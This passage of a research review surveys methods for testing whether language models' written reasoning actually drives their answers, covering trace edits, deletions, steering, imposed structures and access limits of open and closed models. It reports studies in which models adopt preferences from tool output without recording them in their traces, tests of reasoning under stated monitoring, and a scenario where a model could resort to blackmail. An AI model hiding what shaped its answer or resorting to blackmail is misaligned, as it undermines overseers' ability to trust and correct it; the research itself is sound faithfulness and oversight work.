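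In all 15 models, V was lower when the preference came from a tool than when it came from the user, and lower for raw material than for a summary. The gap between user and tool ranged from 8 percentage points in GLM 5.2 to 77 in OLMo 3.1-32B. Some of the larger gaps are smaller when measured by unrecorded adoption, because the OLMo models seldom followed preferences that came from a tool. Unrecorded adoption was still higher for tools than for the user in every model, by 3 to 21 points.

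The cause is unclear. The tool version also includes a tool call that the researchers wrote for the model, so the two versions differ in more than the position of the text. Raw material is also harder to interpret than a summary, but a gap of about 13 or 14 points in V remained after Gema and colleagues adjusted for how clear the models found each text. The absolute level of V is also uncertain. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each trace recorded the decision, and a second judge found the same main pattern but gave higher figures for every model.

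Asking for more disclosure did not reliably help. One system prompt told the models to attribute each relevant piece of information to its source and explain how it shaped the answer. This narrowed the user-tool gap in unrecorded adoption in seven models and widened it in four. In the three Qwen 3.5 models, the gap narrowed mainly because unrecorded adoption rose for preferences in the user's message. Telling the models that a system would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points.

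Gema and colleagues did not test whether the traces affected the answers. A model could write the decision in a sentence that has no effect on the text that follows. A preference that never appears in the trace could also influence the answer, and editing the written steps would not reveal this influence.

### Which models allow which tests

Most tests of individual steps require the raw trace, which the leading companies no longer provide. In late November 2026, Anthropic's *Thinking*, part of its developer documentation, stated that Claude returns summaries of its reasoning and never the raw text. A different model writes the summaries. A sentence missing from a summary may therefore still be in the trace, and the summary's wording reveals little about individual tokens.

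Developers can't change the trace either. Claude's full reasoning comes back encrypted, and recent models can reject a request if the developer changes an earlier message and then sends the reasoning back. This rules out keeping a trace while changing the question, as Paul and colleagues did with Vulcan and Neptune. Claude 4.6 and later models also refuse to continue an answer that the developer has started, which rules out the usual answer cue. Several models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, may refuse requests to include their internal reasoning in the visible answer.

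According to its guide to reasoning models, OpenAI likewise provides summaries on request but not the raw reasoning. Developers cannot turn reasoning off in GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna as the three models that allow this. In the same document, OpenAI tells developers to remove requests for token probabilities unless reasoning is off, so these probabilities are apparently available only for answers without a trace.

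Google's *Gemini thinking* also describes optional summaries, using Gemini 3.8 Flash as its example. According to an earlier version of Google's guide, developers cannot turn off reasoning in Gemini 3.1 Pro, and even the "minimal" setting on some other models does not guarantee that reasoning is off. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a post on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not return token probabilities. Another user's post, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, quotes an error message saying that the preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro do not support them.

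Anyone with enough computing power can run an open-weight model and record everything it computes. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how services that host the company's open-weight models can return the raw trace, and notes that OpenAI's own hosted models do not offer this. Gema and colleagues could read the traces of much larger open-weight models, including the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek V4 Pro.

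| Access | Examples | Tests this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | GPT-OSS, DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2, Kimi K2.6 | Editing the raw trace, forcing answers, reading token probabilities, and probing or changing hidden states |
| Summaries at most, reasoning can be off | GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 | The no-reasoning baseline, and changes to the question |
| Summaries at most, reasoning always on | GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Changes to the question |

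Token probabilities make small effects easier to detect. An edit might lower the probability of "yes" from 95% to 80%, but a single sampled answer would usually still be "yes". Without access to these probabilities, a researcher has to estimate them by repeating the question, and with 100 runs the standard error can be as large as 5 percentage points.

A researcher could paste an edited trace into a new message to a closed model and ask for an answer. But the trace would then be part of the user's message, and the model may treat it differently from its own reasoning. The model might also generate new hidden reasoning before it answers.

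## Choosing candidate variables and outcomes in open-ended tasks

Suppose Tom arrives at a dinner party an hour late and finds that everyone has already eaten. A model has to judge whether he would take offence, and it writes this trace:

> Guests usually expect the host to wait. But Tom was an hour late and hadn't called. He would probably feel embarrassed rather than insulted, so he wouldn't take offence.

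In multiplication, a known program supplies the values to edit, their alternatives and the result of each edit. For Tom's question, the researcher has to decide what to change and what to measure.

### Five obstacles

Tom's question has no reference program, so nobody can list in advance the values that a trace about it should contain. The model may reason from etiquette in one trace, from Tom's character in another and from how well he knows the host in a third, and all of these can be sensible. Zhu and colleagues point out that a general-purpose model has to choose a procedure first, in effect writing a program before running it. They say intermediate results are hard to identify even in school maths problems such as GSM8K. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) treats reasoning as a path through a tree of possible steps, and notes that in open-ended tasks such as creative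 writing this tree is often ambiguous, if it exists at all.

An edit to such a trace usually has no predicted target either. If the researcher changes "an hour late" to "twenty minutes late", people will disagree about whether the answer should change, and neither answer would clearly show that the model used the edit. *The Illusion of What If* (2026), which tests models on "what if" questions with free-text answers, describes the possible causes in such questions as underspecified. Often a researcher can predict only a direction, for example that "yes" should become more likely. The prediction is still worth recording beforehand, but a shift in that direction is weak evidence, because an edit that merely confuses the model could easily push a yes-or-no answer the same way.

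World knowledge often lets a model bypass the trace. If a researcher changes "vegetarians don't eat meat" to "vegetarians eat meat" in a trace, the model may still answer that a vegetarian wouldn't order the steak. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers before and after the trace on multiple-choice tasks, including commonsense questions. On most of these tasks, traces were already known to add little accuracy. The trace changed the initial answer in about 25% of cases for ordinary instruction-tuned models, 24% for models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, and 65% for distilled models, which learn from the traces of a stronger model. Lewis-Lim and colleagues note that a model whose answer stays the same may still have considered an alternative and returned to its original view.

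A trace can also contain the same information twice, and in commonsense traces the repetition is easy to miss because the wording differs. A trace about whether to water the garden might mention that it rained all night and, two sentences later, that the soil is still wet. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) reports that reasoning models often bring back an important idea later in the trace after someone removes it.

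The answer may be longer than one token, and comparing longer answers word by word can be misleading. If the question is what Tom should say to the host, "Sorry I'm so late" and "I apologise for keeping you waiting" are nearly the same answer, although they begin with different words. "I'm not hungry" and "I'm not angry" share most of their words but mean different things.

### What to change

The researcher can choose units of several sizes:

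| Unit | Example | What speaks for it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | "hour" | The model reads and writes tokens, so tests of hidden states can target one exactly | A token often means little by itself |
| Entity | "the host" | It is easy to swap and to follow through the trace | Many swaps should make no difference |
| Proposition | Tom hadn't called | It can be true or false, so reversing it at least suggests a direction | A person or another model has to extract it |
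| Sentence | "But Tom was an hour late and hadn't called." | A program can find it, and the text stays readable without it | It may contain several propositions |
| Cluster of similar sentences | Every sentence about lateness in 500 traces | Averaging reduces the influence of wording and chance | It describes a tendency across traces |

Single tokens can have large effects that are hard to interpret. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes deleting tokens one at a time from causal reasoning prompts. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly every time, but its accuracy fell to about zero when "hard" was deleted from "hard-working". Tokens in a trace may behave differently from tokens in a prompt, but a similar result in a trace would not make "hard" an intermediate variable, because nothing about its content predicts the new answer.

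Another reason to choose larger units is that testing them takes fewer runs of the model. Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Credit*, tested spans of maths traces such as "23 + 45 = 68" by replacing each with a meaningless placeholder of the same length. This took 5 to 10 runs per trace, whereas testing every token would have taken 200 to 500. They also argue that "23", "+" and "45" are not reasoning steps on their own.

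The results suggest that the spans reflect real features of maths traces. Chains of calculations were about 11 times as common among the most important spans as among those of low importance. For 3.5% of the 13,737 spans, hiding the content made the answer more likely. However, the method finds spans by searching for arithmetic expressions, intermediate calculations and sentence boundaries. In a trace about a dinner party, it would find only the sentence boundaries.

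An entity is a good unit when the model's knowledge depends on it. In the earlier sports example, changing Jamal Murray from "a basketball player" to "a hockey player" in the trace has a clear predicted target, because the sentence about him should become implausible. The edit may still have no effect because the model learned who Murray is in training, so an invented player would be a better test. Changing Tom's name to Sam should have no effect, so this kind of swap is a useful control.

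For most commonsense traces, it makes sense to look for candidate variables sentence by sentence, then test the individual propositions within those sentences. Deleting the second sentence of Tom's trace may show that the sentence matters, but not whether the model relied on his lateness or on his failure to call. Changing "hadn't called" to "had called" tests the failure to call separately from the lateness.

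Macar and colleagues clustered similar sentences across many traces about job applicants' résumés. The same method could show that sentences about lateness generally make "no" more likely in questions like Tom's, but not that the model used the sentence about lateness in this trace.

### What to measure

When a question has fixed options, the probability of each option is usually the most sensitive outcome. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tracked the probability of the model's eventual answer as they added the steps of its trace one by one. If A is the final answer, q the question and r₁ to rᵢ the first i steps, they measured

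cᵢ = P(A | q, r₁, …, rᵢ)

with an answer cue after each step. On most tasks, these probabilities stayed nearly flat for instruction-tuned models. For distilled models they rose, often sharply near the end and frequently on the last step. For the reasoning model QwQ-32B, they moved noticeably even when the answer stayed the same, which a simple count of changed answers would have missed.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues take a late rise as a sign that the distilled models needed the whole trace. But the last step of a trace often states the answer, so a rise there may show only that the model can copy it. Editing earlier steps would help distinguish these explanations.

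A second model can act as a judge and sort free-text answers into classes. Macar and colleagues did this in a scenario where a model could resort to blackmail, using six classes that ranged from explicit blackmail to acceptance of the situation. For Tom, the classes might be "offended", "not offended" and "it depends". This method treats different wordings of the same answer as equal and needs no token probabilities, but detecting small effects requires many sampled answers. The judge can also make mistakes, and the method misses changes within a class. Researchers should fix the classes before they see any results and check some of the judge's decisions by hand.

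Macar and colleagues compared the shares of answers in each class using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(p, q) = Σ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ)

Here p and q are the distributions after and before the change, and k runs over the classes. The measure works for any number of classes, but it doesn't show the direction of the change. The divergence is about 0.22 whether the share of "offended" answers rises from 20% to 50% or falls from 80% to 50%. With only two classes, the difference in percentage points is more informative, and Macar and colleagues used it for their yes-or-no decisions.

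A third outcome is the log probability of the model's original output. Khandoga and colleagues calculated, for each span s of a trace t and answer a,

D(s) = log P(a | q, t without s) − log P(a | q, t)

A negative value means the answer became less likely without the span. Computing this value takes one model run per edit and requires no predicted target, judge or repeated sampling. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar log ratio to measure how much each prompt token contributes to a whole response, so the idea also works for long answers.

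However, the original wording can become less likely while the meaning stays the same. For example, an edit might shift the model from "Sorry I'm so late" to "I apologise for keeping you waiting". The score also doesn't show what the model would answer instead. Khandoga and colleagues consider the score well defined in maths because each problem has a single answer that a program can check, and they expect it to be less useful where correctness depends on many parts of the output.

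Summing log probabilities over tokens can also make small effects on long outputs look large. If an edit lowers the log probability of each token in a 40-token answer by 0.05, the total falls by 2. If it lowers the probability of a one-word answer from 90% to 60%, the log probability falls by only 0.41, although this effect is probably more important. Dividing by the number of tokens dilutes effects on the first few tokens. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) reports that tokens near the end of a response tend to have higher log probabilities than those at the beginning. Once an answer has begun "Yes, he would", the rest may follow almost regardless of the trace.

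Researchers can also compare the whole distribution over answers without specifying what should change. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) masks single tokens and measures the KL divergence at the point where the model gives its answer. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) blocked the model's access to the entire trace while it answered. They expected the distribution to shift more in models whose traces are more faithful.

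Jia and colleagues compared two models on science questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of its traces and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%, but blocking the trace shifted Qwen3-8B's answers less. They conclude that the size of this shift is an unreliable measure when used alone. The comparison may also be flawed, because a model can acknowledge a hint without using the trace to reach its answer. Either way, a large shift in the answers needs more support before it counts as evidence of an intermediate variable.

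### Using confidence to nominate candidates

A long trace can contain thousands of tokens, so it would help to have a cheap way of deciding where to look first. Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, use the model's own confidence. If ℓₜ is the log probability of token t when the model wrote it, its score is

zₜ = (ℓₜ − mean of ℓ) / standard deviation of ℓ

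with the mean and standard deviation taken over the whole response. A positive score means that the model was more confident than usual. The model calculates the log probabilities anyway as it writes, so the scores cost almost nothing. Zeng and colleagues treat stretches with high scores as the core of the reasoning and regard the rest as largely redundant.

In one of their traces, an early "Wait" with a score of +0.47 introduced a useful correction. A later one, with a score of −4.13, led the model to recheck a step it had already confirmed, which added about 700 tokens. Because this is a single trace, the pattern may not hold in others.

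The score doesn't show causation, because calculating it doesn't involve changing anything. It can also favour the wrong word. After writing "airlines ask for two", a model may give "hours" a probability close to 1, although "two" is the value that matters. *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* (2026) makes a similar point about surprisal, a token's negative log probability, which reflects how predictable the token is in its context and not how important it is for the reasoning.

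In a separate deletion test, Zeng and colleagues removed a fifth of the tokens from Qwen3-4B's maths traces and had the model answer again. On the MATH dataset, correctness fell by 2.6% when they removed high-scoring stretches, 1.1% for random stretches and 0.8% for low-scoring ones. The order was the same on harder olympiad problems. This is causal evidence that the high-scoring stretches matter more than the others in maths, but the effects are small, and the test doesn't identify individual variables or cover commonsense tasks.

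Other researchers look for important tokens where the model is least certain. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) treats high-entropy tokens, where the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens, as forks in the reasoning. But often the model is uncertain only about phrasing. In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025), fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens served to plan the solution. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a choice between "company" and "company's". It uses entropy only to select positions, then describes swapping the token at each position and generating new continuations to see whether the choice matters.

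*Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds no consensus on what entropy captures in a trace. A sensible approach is to test steps in the order given by either score, along with some randomly chosen steps. If the random steps matter as often as the ones ranked first, the score isn't helping to find the steps that matter.

### Imposing a structure

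Researchers can avoid several of these obstacles by specifying the intermediate variables in advance. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) asked models to fill in a fixed structure before making a decision. They chose tasks in which a simple rule or a program can calculate the decision from the structure, so they could predict which decision should follow from each edit to it.

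In RiceChem, for example, the model grades a student's chemistry answer by marking each item on a checklist as true or false. The grade is the number of true items. In one case, the model correctly marked seven of eight items as true and gave a grade of 7. Somov and colleagues changed one of these to false and had the model grade the answer again, with the question and the student's answer still in the prompt. It gave a 6, as predicted.

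Let M be the structure that the model writes, Y its decision and C the rule. After an edit, M\* is the new structure and Y\* the new decision. The researchers define two measures of faithfulness:

F_ID = share of cases where C(M) = Y  
F_Strong = share of cases where C(M) = Y and C(M\*) = Y\*

F_ID ("in-distribution") measures how often the decision agrees with the model's own structure. A model can score well by answering from the question and filling in a structure that happens to match. F_Strong also requires the decision to follow an edit to the structure, so the gap between the two scores measures how much of the agreement disappears when the structure is edited.

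The experiment covered twelve open-weight models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3, Falcon 3 and Gemma 2 families, with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters. The table shows averages over all twelve.

| Dataset and task | Structure | Edit | F_ID | F_Strong | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem: grade a chemistry answer | Checklist | Flip items | 63% | 46% | 18 |
| AVeriTeC: check a factual claim | Yes-or-no sub-questions | Flip answers | 70% | 46% | 24 |
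| TabFact: check a statement against a table | Formal query | Swap columns or operators | 29% | 22% | 7 |
| CRUXEval: predict the output of a short program | Execution trace | Change a variable | 46% | 23% | 24 |

Somov and colleagues report an average gap of around 18 to 23 points on three of the datasets, which matches their results if we leave out the largest model. The gap on TabFact is small, but models' decisions there seldom agreed with their own queries initially, so there was little agreement to lose. Dividing F_Strong by F_ID gives a fairer comparison. By that measure, roughly three quarters of the initial agreement remained on TabFact, but only half on CRUXEval.

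Larger models did not always follow the structure more closely. On RiceChem, where the grade depends on counting items, the strongest models had gaps of only 6 to 13 points. On CRUXEval, Qwen3-235B agreed with its own execution trace in 74% of cases but also followed the edit in only 16%. A capable model can work out the program's output from the code, which is still in the prompt, so it needs the trace less.

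### Corrections, tools and training

Somov and colleagues edited the structure the model had filled in. If it was incorrect, they replaced it with the correct version. If it was already correct, they made a counterfactual edit, changing it to imply a different decision. Models generally followed counterfactual edits more often than corrections, most clearly on RiceChem and TabFact. The two rates were closer on AVeriTeC.

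The researchers conclude that an edit can disrupt a right answer more easily than it can repair a wrong one. But they could make corrections only on problems where the model had already made a mistake. Those problems were probably harder, which may explain part of the difference. A further experiment could check this by replacing the same faulty structure with the correct version in one run and a different faulty version in another.

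One of their examples also shows why F_Strong includes the decision before the edit. The model marked four checklist items as true but gave a grade of 6. After the researchers supplied the correct checklist, with two true items, it gave a 2. They present this as a successful correction and describe the original checklist as supporting a 6. But the case should fail F_Strong by their definition, because the model's first grade didn't match its original checklist.

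A model may fail to follow an edit because it ignores the structure or because it can't apply the rule. To separate these explanations, Somov and colleagues gave eight of the models a tool that applies the rule to the structure the model passes it, and counted the tool's output as the decision. With the tool, the gap fell below 3 points in most cases, but it was still 26 points for Gemma-2 2B on RiceChem.

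Somov and colleagues conclude that the original gap was largely due to computational difficulty. That seems too strong, because the tool also closes the bypass path. The tool receives only the structure, so the model can pass the test by copying the edited version into the tool call, which is how they themselves explain the improvement on CRUXEval. The size of the improvement is also uncertain, because some of the starting gaps in this part of the study differ from those in the main results. For Qwen-3 8B on AVeriTeC, the gap is 63 points in one and 41 in the other.

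With the tool, the models followed the structure more closely, but their average accuracy fell from 49% to 28% on TabFact and from 40% to 30% on CRUXEval. A tool that applies the rule exactly will carry any mistake in the structure into the decision.

Stronger instructions to follow the structure had mixed effects. The standard prompt didn't mention that anyone might edit the structure, so a model could reasonably treat a conflict with the question as an error. The strongest prompt told the model to treat the structure as the ultimate truth, even against common sense. On AVeriTeC, this raised F_Strong from 50% to 76% for Qwen-3 32B but lowered it from 31% to 21% for Qwen-3 8B. An increase shows that the model can follow the structure when told to, but not that it relies on the structure without that instruction.

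The researchers also trained two models with direct preference optimization, a method that makes preferred responses more likely than rejected ones. The preferred responses followed the edited structure, and the rejected ones kept the original decision. For Qwen-3 8B, F_Strong rose from 52% to 73% on RiceChem and from 30% to 37% on CRUXEval. On AVeriTeC, its accuracy rose from 63% to 92% and F_ID from 72% to 93%, but F_Strong fell from 31% to 29%. A model can therefore become more accurate and more consistent with its own structure without following edits any better. Preference training may be useful for building an editable system, but because it changes the model, the results don't describe the original one.

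### What a fixed structure costs

A fixed structure makes edits testable, but the model no longer reasons in its own way. Somov and colleagues specified the format, gave worked examples and switched off the Qwen models' built-in reasoning. For the eleven models tested with and without the structure, requiring the checklist lowered average accuracy on AVeriTeC from 82% to about 61%. On TabFact, requiring a query raised it from 41% to about 47%, and on RiceChem it stayed at 27%. At least on AVeriTeC, the models must have solved the problem differently when they had to use the structure.

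The rule can also be wrong for the question. Suppose a researcher gives the model a checklist for Tom with three items: he was very late, he hadn't called, and the host had saved him a plate. The rule is that Tom won't take offence if at least two are true. The model marks only the first two as true and answers that he won't take offence. The researcher then changes "he hadn't called" to false, so only one item is true and the rule predicts that Tom will take offence. If the model repeats its original answer, it may have ignored the edit. But it may also have used the edit and judged that being very late was reason enough for Tom not to complain. The test counts both as failures, although the second is good reasoning.

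Somov and colleagues put an answer cue such as "Final grade" straight after the edited structure, so the model can't explain the difference before answering. Letting it write a sentence first would help show whether it had noticed the edit and rejected the rule.

A structured test is therefore most informative when the structure resembles what the model writes without it. For Tom's question, the researcher could collect a few dozen free traces, build the checklist from the considerations that recur in them, and compare the answers with and without the checklist. If adding the checklist changes the answers before anyone has edited it, the results of editing it probably won't carry over to the free traces.

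## Editing and deleting steps of the written reasoning

Somov and colleagues could predict the result of each edit because their models had to fill in a fixed structure. Researchers can rarely make such predictions for a free-form trace, but they can still change or delete a step and see whether the answer changes. The earliest experiments of this kind ran into most of the problems that later ones tried to solve.

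### Early tests of whole traces

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested a 175-billion-parameter assistant model on eight multiple-choice tasks. They collected 100 traces for each question, with about four sentences per trace, and changed them in four ways:

- They cut the trace short after each sentence and asked for an answer.
- They replaced one sentence with a version containing a mistake, deleted everything after it and let the model continue.
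- They reworded the first part of the trace and let the model continue.
- They replaced the entire trace with dots.

Filler dots did not improve accuracy, so extra computation alone did not explain why traces helped this model. Filler does help some later models, however. Reworded traces led to about the same accuracy as the originals, which suggests that the benefit didn't come from a code hidden in the exact wording.

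Lanham and colleagues plotted how often the model kept its original answer against the position of the cut or mistake. The area over the curve (AOC) is 0 if the answer never changes and grows as the answer changes more often.

| Task | AOC, cuts | AOC, mistakes | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (verbal reasoning) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
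| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The traces affected answers much more on some tasks than on others, and a trace could affect an answer without improving it. On LogiQA, traces raised accuracy by only about one point, but changing them often changed the answer.

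The low values at the bottom of the table are harder to interpret. On ARC Easy, the model's accuracy was 96% with a trace and 96% without one, so both answers must have been correct, and therefore identical, on at least 92% of questions. The measured effect would be small whether or not the model read the trace.

The same difficulty affects comparisons between models. Lanham and colleagues found that on seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. They took this as a sign that larger models reason less faithfully. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison with open models and found similar trends in some of them. But they noticed that weak models often choose the same letter regardless of the options, and corrected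 for this:

normalized unfaithfulness = (share of answers that stay the same with and without a trace) / (share that keep the same letter when the options change places)

The corrected measure correlated strongly with accuracy (R² = 0.74, compared with 0.025 before the correction), so it may mostly reflect how well a model can do the task. Comparing answers with and without a trace is still a useful baseline, but newer methods test the steps one at a time.

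An example from Lanham and colleagues also shows how multiple-choice options can hide the effect of an edit. In the question, 30% of the people in an imaginary country own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. In the original trace, the model multiplied the two percentages and chose 7.2%. After an edit changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues describe this as choosing the closest option, but 7.2% is slightly closer to 6%. If the model had chosen the closest option, it would have given its original answer despite using the altered number.

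### Predicted answers and shared credit

*Causal Abstraction for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Arithmetic Word Problems* (Tan, 2023) treats the steps of a trace as variables. Causal abstraction tests whether a complicated system responds to changes the same way as a simpler causal model. In one problem, a raspberry bush has 6 clusters of 20 fruit and 67 individual fruit. The trace gives 120 raspberries in the clusters, for a total of 187. When Tan changed 120 to 206, Google's PaLM Bison answered 273, the sum of 206 and 67, as the simple model predicts.

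Tan tested three models on 27 school maths problems for which all three had written correct traces. When Tan edited intermediate values in the traces, PaLM Bison gave the predicted answer 80.3% of the time, Cohere Command 66.3% and GPT-3.5 60.3%. This was good evidence that general-purpose models could use the numbers they wrote. Zhu et al., Kang et al. and Somov et al. later used the same idea, but covered more cases and examined the failures more closely.

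Each of these edits also introduced an error, because the question still implied the original value. GPT-3.5 sometimes pointed out the mistake and restored the correct number. When Tan instead changed a number in the question, which created no contradiction, GPT-3.5 gave the predicted answer 94.8% of the time. Contradictions may therefore explain some of the failures, though the comparison isn't exact because the model wrote a new trace after the question changed.

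Lanham and colleagues also cite work by Gao from 2023, which used Shapley values to show that some tokens in a trace matter much more than others. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. For a trace, the payoff v(S) can be the probability of the model's answer when only the steps in S are present. The Shapley value of step i is then

φᵢ = average of v(S with i) − v(S)

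where S contains the steps that come before i in some order of adding them, and the average covers all possible orders.

Suppose Mia's trace states the two-hour rule twice, and the probability of "three o'clock" is 0.9 with either sentence or both, and 0.2 with neither. Deleting one sentence at a time gives each a score of 0. With Shapley values, the sentence added first contributes 0.7 and the other contributes nothing, so each averages 0.35 over the two orders.

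An exact calculation needs the payoff for every combination of steps, and a 20-step trace has more than a million combinations. Most newer measures need much less computation, but they don't share credit between repeated steps in this way.

### The True-Thinking Score

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, test each step in two contexts, one intact and one damaged. Let q be the question, s the step, C the steps before it and y\* the answer the model gives after the complete trace. They obtain the True-Thinking Score (TTS) as follows:

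1. They append "The final result is" after s and record the probability of y\*.
2. They replace s with an altered version, s′, and record the probability again. The difference measures necessity.
3. They alter the numbers in all the earlier steps, which gives a damaged context C′, and repeat both measurements. The new difference measures sufficiency.
4. They average the absolute values of the two differences.

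In symbols:

necessity = P(y\* | q, C, s) − P(y\* | q, C, s′)  
sufficiency = P(y\* | q, C′, s) − P(y\* | q, C′, s′)  
TTS = ½ (|necessity| + |sufficiency|)

To alter a step, they raise or lower its numbers by a random amount from 1 to 3, or delete the step if it has no numbers. All four measurements leave out the text after s.

In an invented example, a trace calculates that 12 boxes of 8 pens contain 96 pens, then checks this by adding 80 pens from ten boxes to 16 from the other two. Altering the check lowers the probability of 96 only from 0.95 to 0.93, because the right total is already in the text. If the researchers first damage the earlier total, the probability of 96 is 0.60 with the correct check and 0.10 with an altered one. The score averages the two differences, (0.02 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.26, whereas necessity alone, at 0.02, would suggest that the model barely uses the check.

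Because the score uses absolute values, a step that misleads the model can score as highly as one that helps it. A step can also score highly without being necessary, because altering a number replaces the step with a false one instead of removing it. For example, a model might not need a check but still lose confidence when the altered check contradicts its result. Steps without numbers are deleted instead, so the scores for the two types of step are not quite comparable.

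Zhao and colleagues take a score of 0.005 or less as a sign that a step is decorative. On the MATH dataset, nearly 60% of steps in Qwen3.6-35B scored this low, compared with about 35% in Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% in Nemotron3-Super-120B. Larger models generally had fewer such steps, though Kimi-K2.6, by far the largest of these three, had more than Nemotron3-Super-120B. In a small distilled Qwen model working on competition problems, the average score was about 0.03 and only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3. High- and low-scoring steps alternated within the same trace, and most low-scoring steps were intermediate calculations.

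A low score can also mean that damaging the context had little effect. In one example, a model had simplified an expression to cot x and then checked the result. Altering the check changed the probability of the answer by less than a hundred-billionth in both contexts. The probability was presumably very close to 0 or 1 each time, so even a real influence would barely change it.

### Pruning and steering

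If low-scoring steps have little effect, a model should be able to answer correctly without them. Zhao and colleagues removed steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's traces on MATH and asked for the answer again. The model largely kept its accuracy when they removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps, but accuracy fell quickly when they removed high-scoring steps first. This is stronger evidence than deleting steps one at a time, because a step may score low only because another step can replace it, and removing many steps together would reveal this.

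They also trained the smaller Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 of its own traces after pruning half the steps. On MATH, its accuracy stayed at 88% while the average trace shrank by a third, from 732 to 488 tokens, though Zhao and colleagues report the reduction as 66%. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 76% to 87% with about a fifth fewer tokens. Again, results from a retrained model don't show which steps the original model used.

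The steering experiment changed the hidden states instead of the text. Zhao and colleagues averaged the hidden states at the ends of steps that scored at least 0.9 and subtracted the average for steps that scored 0. They called the result the TrueThinking direction. Adding it to the hidden states of a step should make the model rely on that step more, and subtracting it should do the opposite. They tested this in two situations:

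- In the engagement test, the model answers correctly despite an altered step. Adding the direction should make it follow the error and answer incorrectly.
- In the disengagement test, the altered step has misled the model. Subtracting the direction should restore the correct answer.

The table shows how often the answer changed in this way on MATH, using a direction taken from a different set of competition problems. Each number comes from the layer where the method worked best.

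| Model | Engagement, TrueThinking | Engagement, random direction | Disengagement, TrueThinking | Disengagement, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 (distilled) | 49.8% | 2.0% | 69.2% | 30.2% |
| Llama-3.1 (distilled) | 14.0% | 5.0% | 54.2% | 47.9% |
| Nemotron | 59.5% | 21.5% | 56.3% | 44.6% |

For Qwen, the direction clearly has an effect that a random change does not. The disengagement results are less convincing for the other two models, since a random change restored the correct answer almost as often. The engagement test would be more informative if it checked which wrong answer appeared. An answer that follows from the altered number suggests the model used the step, whereas any other wrong answer might just reflect damage to the computation.

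Adding the direction increased attention to the step by 193% on average. In another test, models had written a correct check but followed earlier errors instead. Adding the direction to the check corrected at most about 51% of these answers. So whether a model uses a correct sentence can depend on its internal state as well as the text.

### Commonsense questions and copied answers

Some reasoning traces contain no numbers to change, so for CommonsenseQA, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-5 write a subtly distorted version of each step. As in maths, most steps had low scores and a few had high ones. Applying the steering direction from competition maths to the middle layers also changed answers on these questions. Zhao and colleagues conclude that models encode a specific variable for true thinking.

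The example in their paper suggests another explanation. The question asks where you would find magazines alongside many other printed works, and the options include "bookstore" and "train station". The original step says that bookstores are designed to sell both books and periodicals, while GPT-5's version says this of train stations.

Both places are answer options, so the edit replaces the right answer with a wrong one. A model could follow the edit by copying the place named in the sentence, without using any intermediate idea about what the place sells. The steering direction might then affect how readily a model copies from a step. This is only one example, but the prompt for inserting mistakes in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) has the same problem, because it requires the wrong value to be a plausible incorrect option from the question.

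It would be better to edit a sentence that doesn't name an option. Suppose the trace first says that the question describes a shop for reading material, and the researcher changes this to a waiting room with reading material. The researcher predicts that the model will now choose "doctor", another of the options. If it does, it must have used the description, because there was no answer to copy.

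In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) measured how much a stated answer can affect the result of a corruption test. Garcia gave Qwen 2.5-3B worked solutions to 300 GSM8K problems and corrupted the last third of each solution. This lowered accuracy by 76 percentage points when the solutions ended with a line such as "The answer is 24", but by only 4 points when Garcia removed that line and kept all the reasoning. A researcher who ran only the first version might have concluded that the late reasoning steps were essential.

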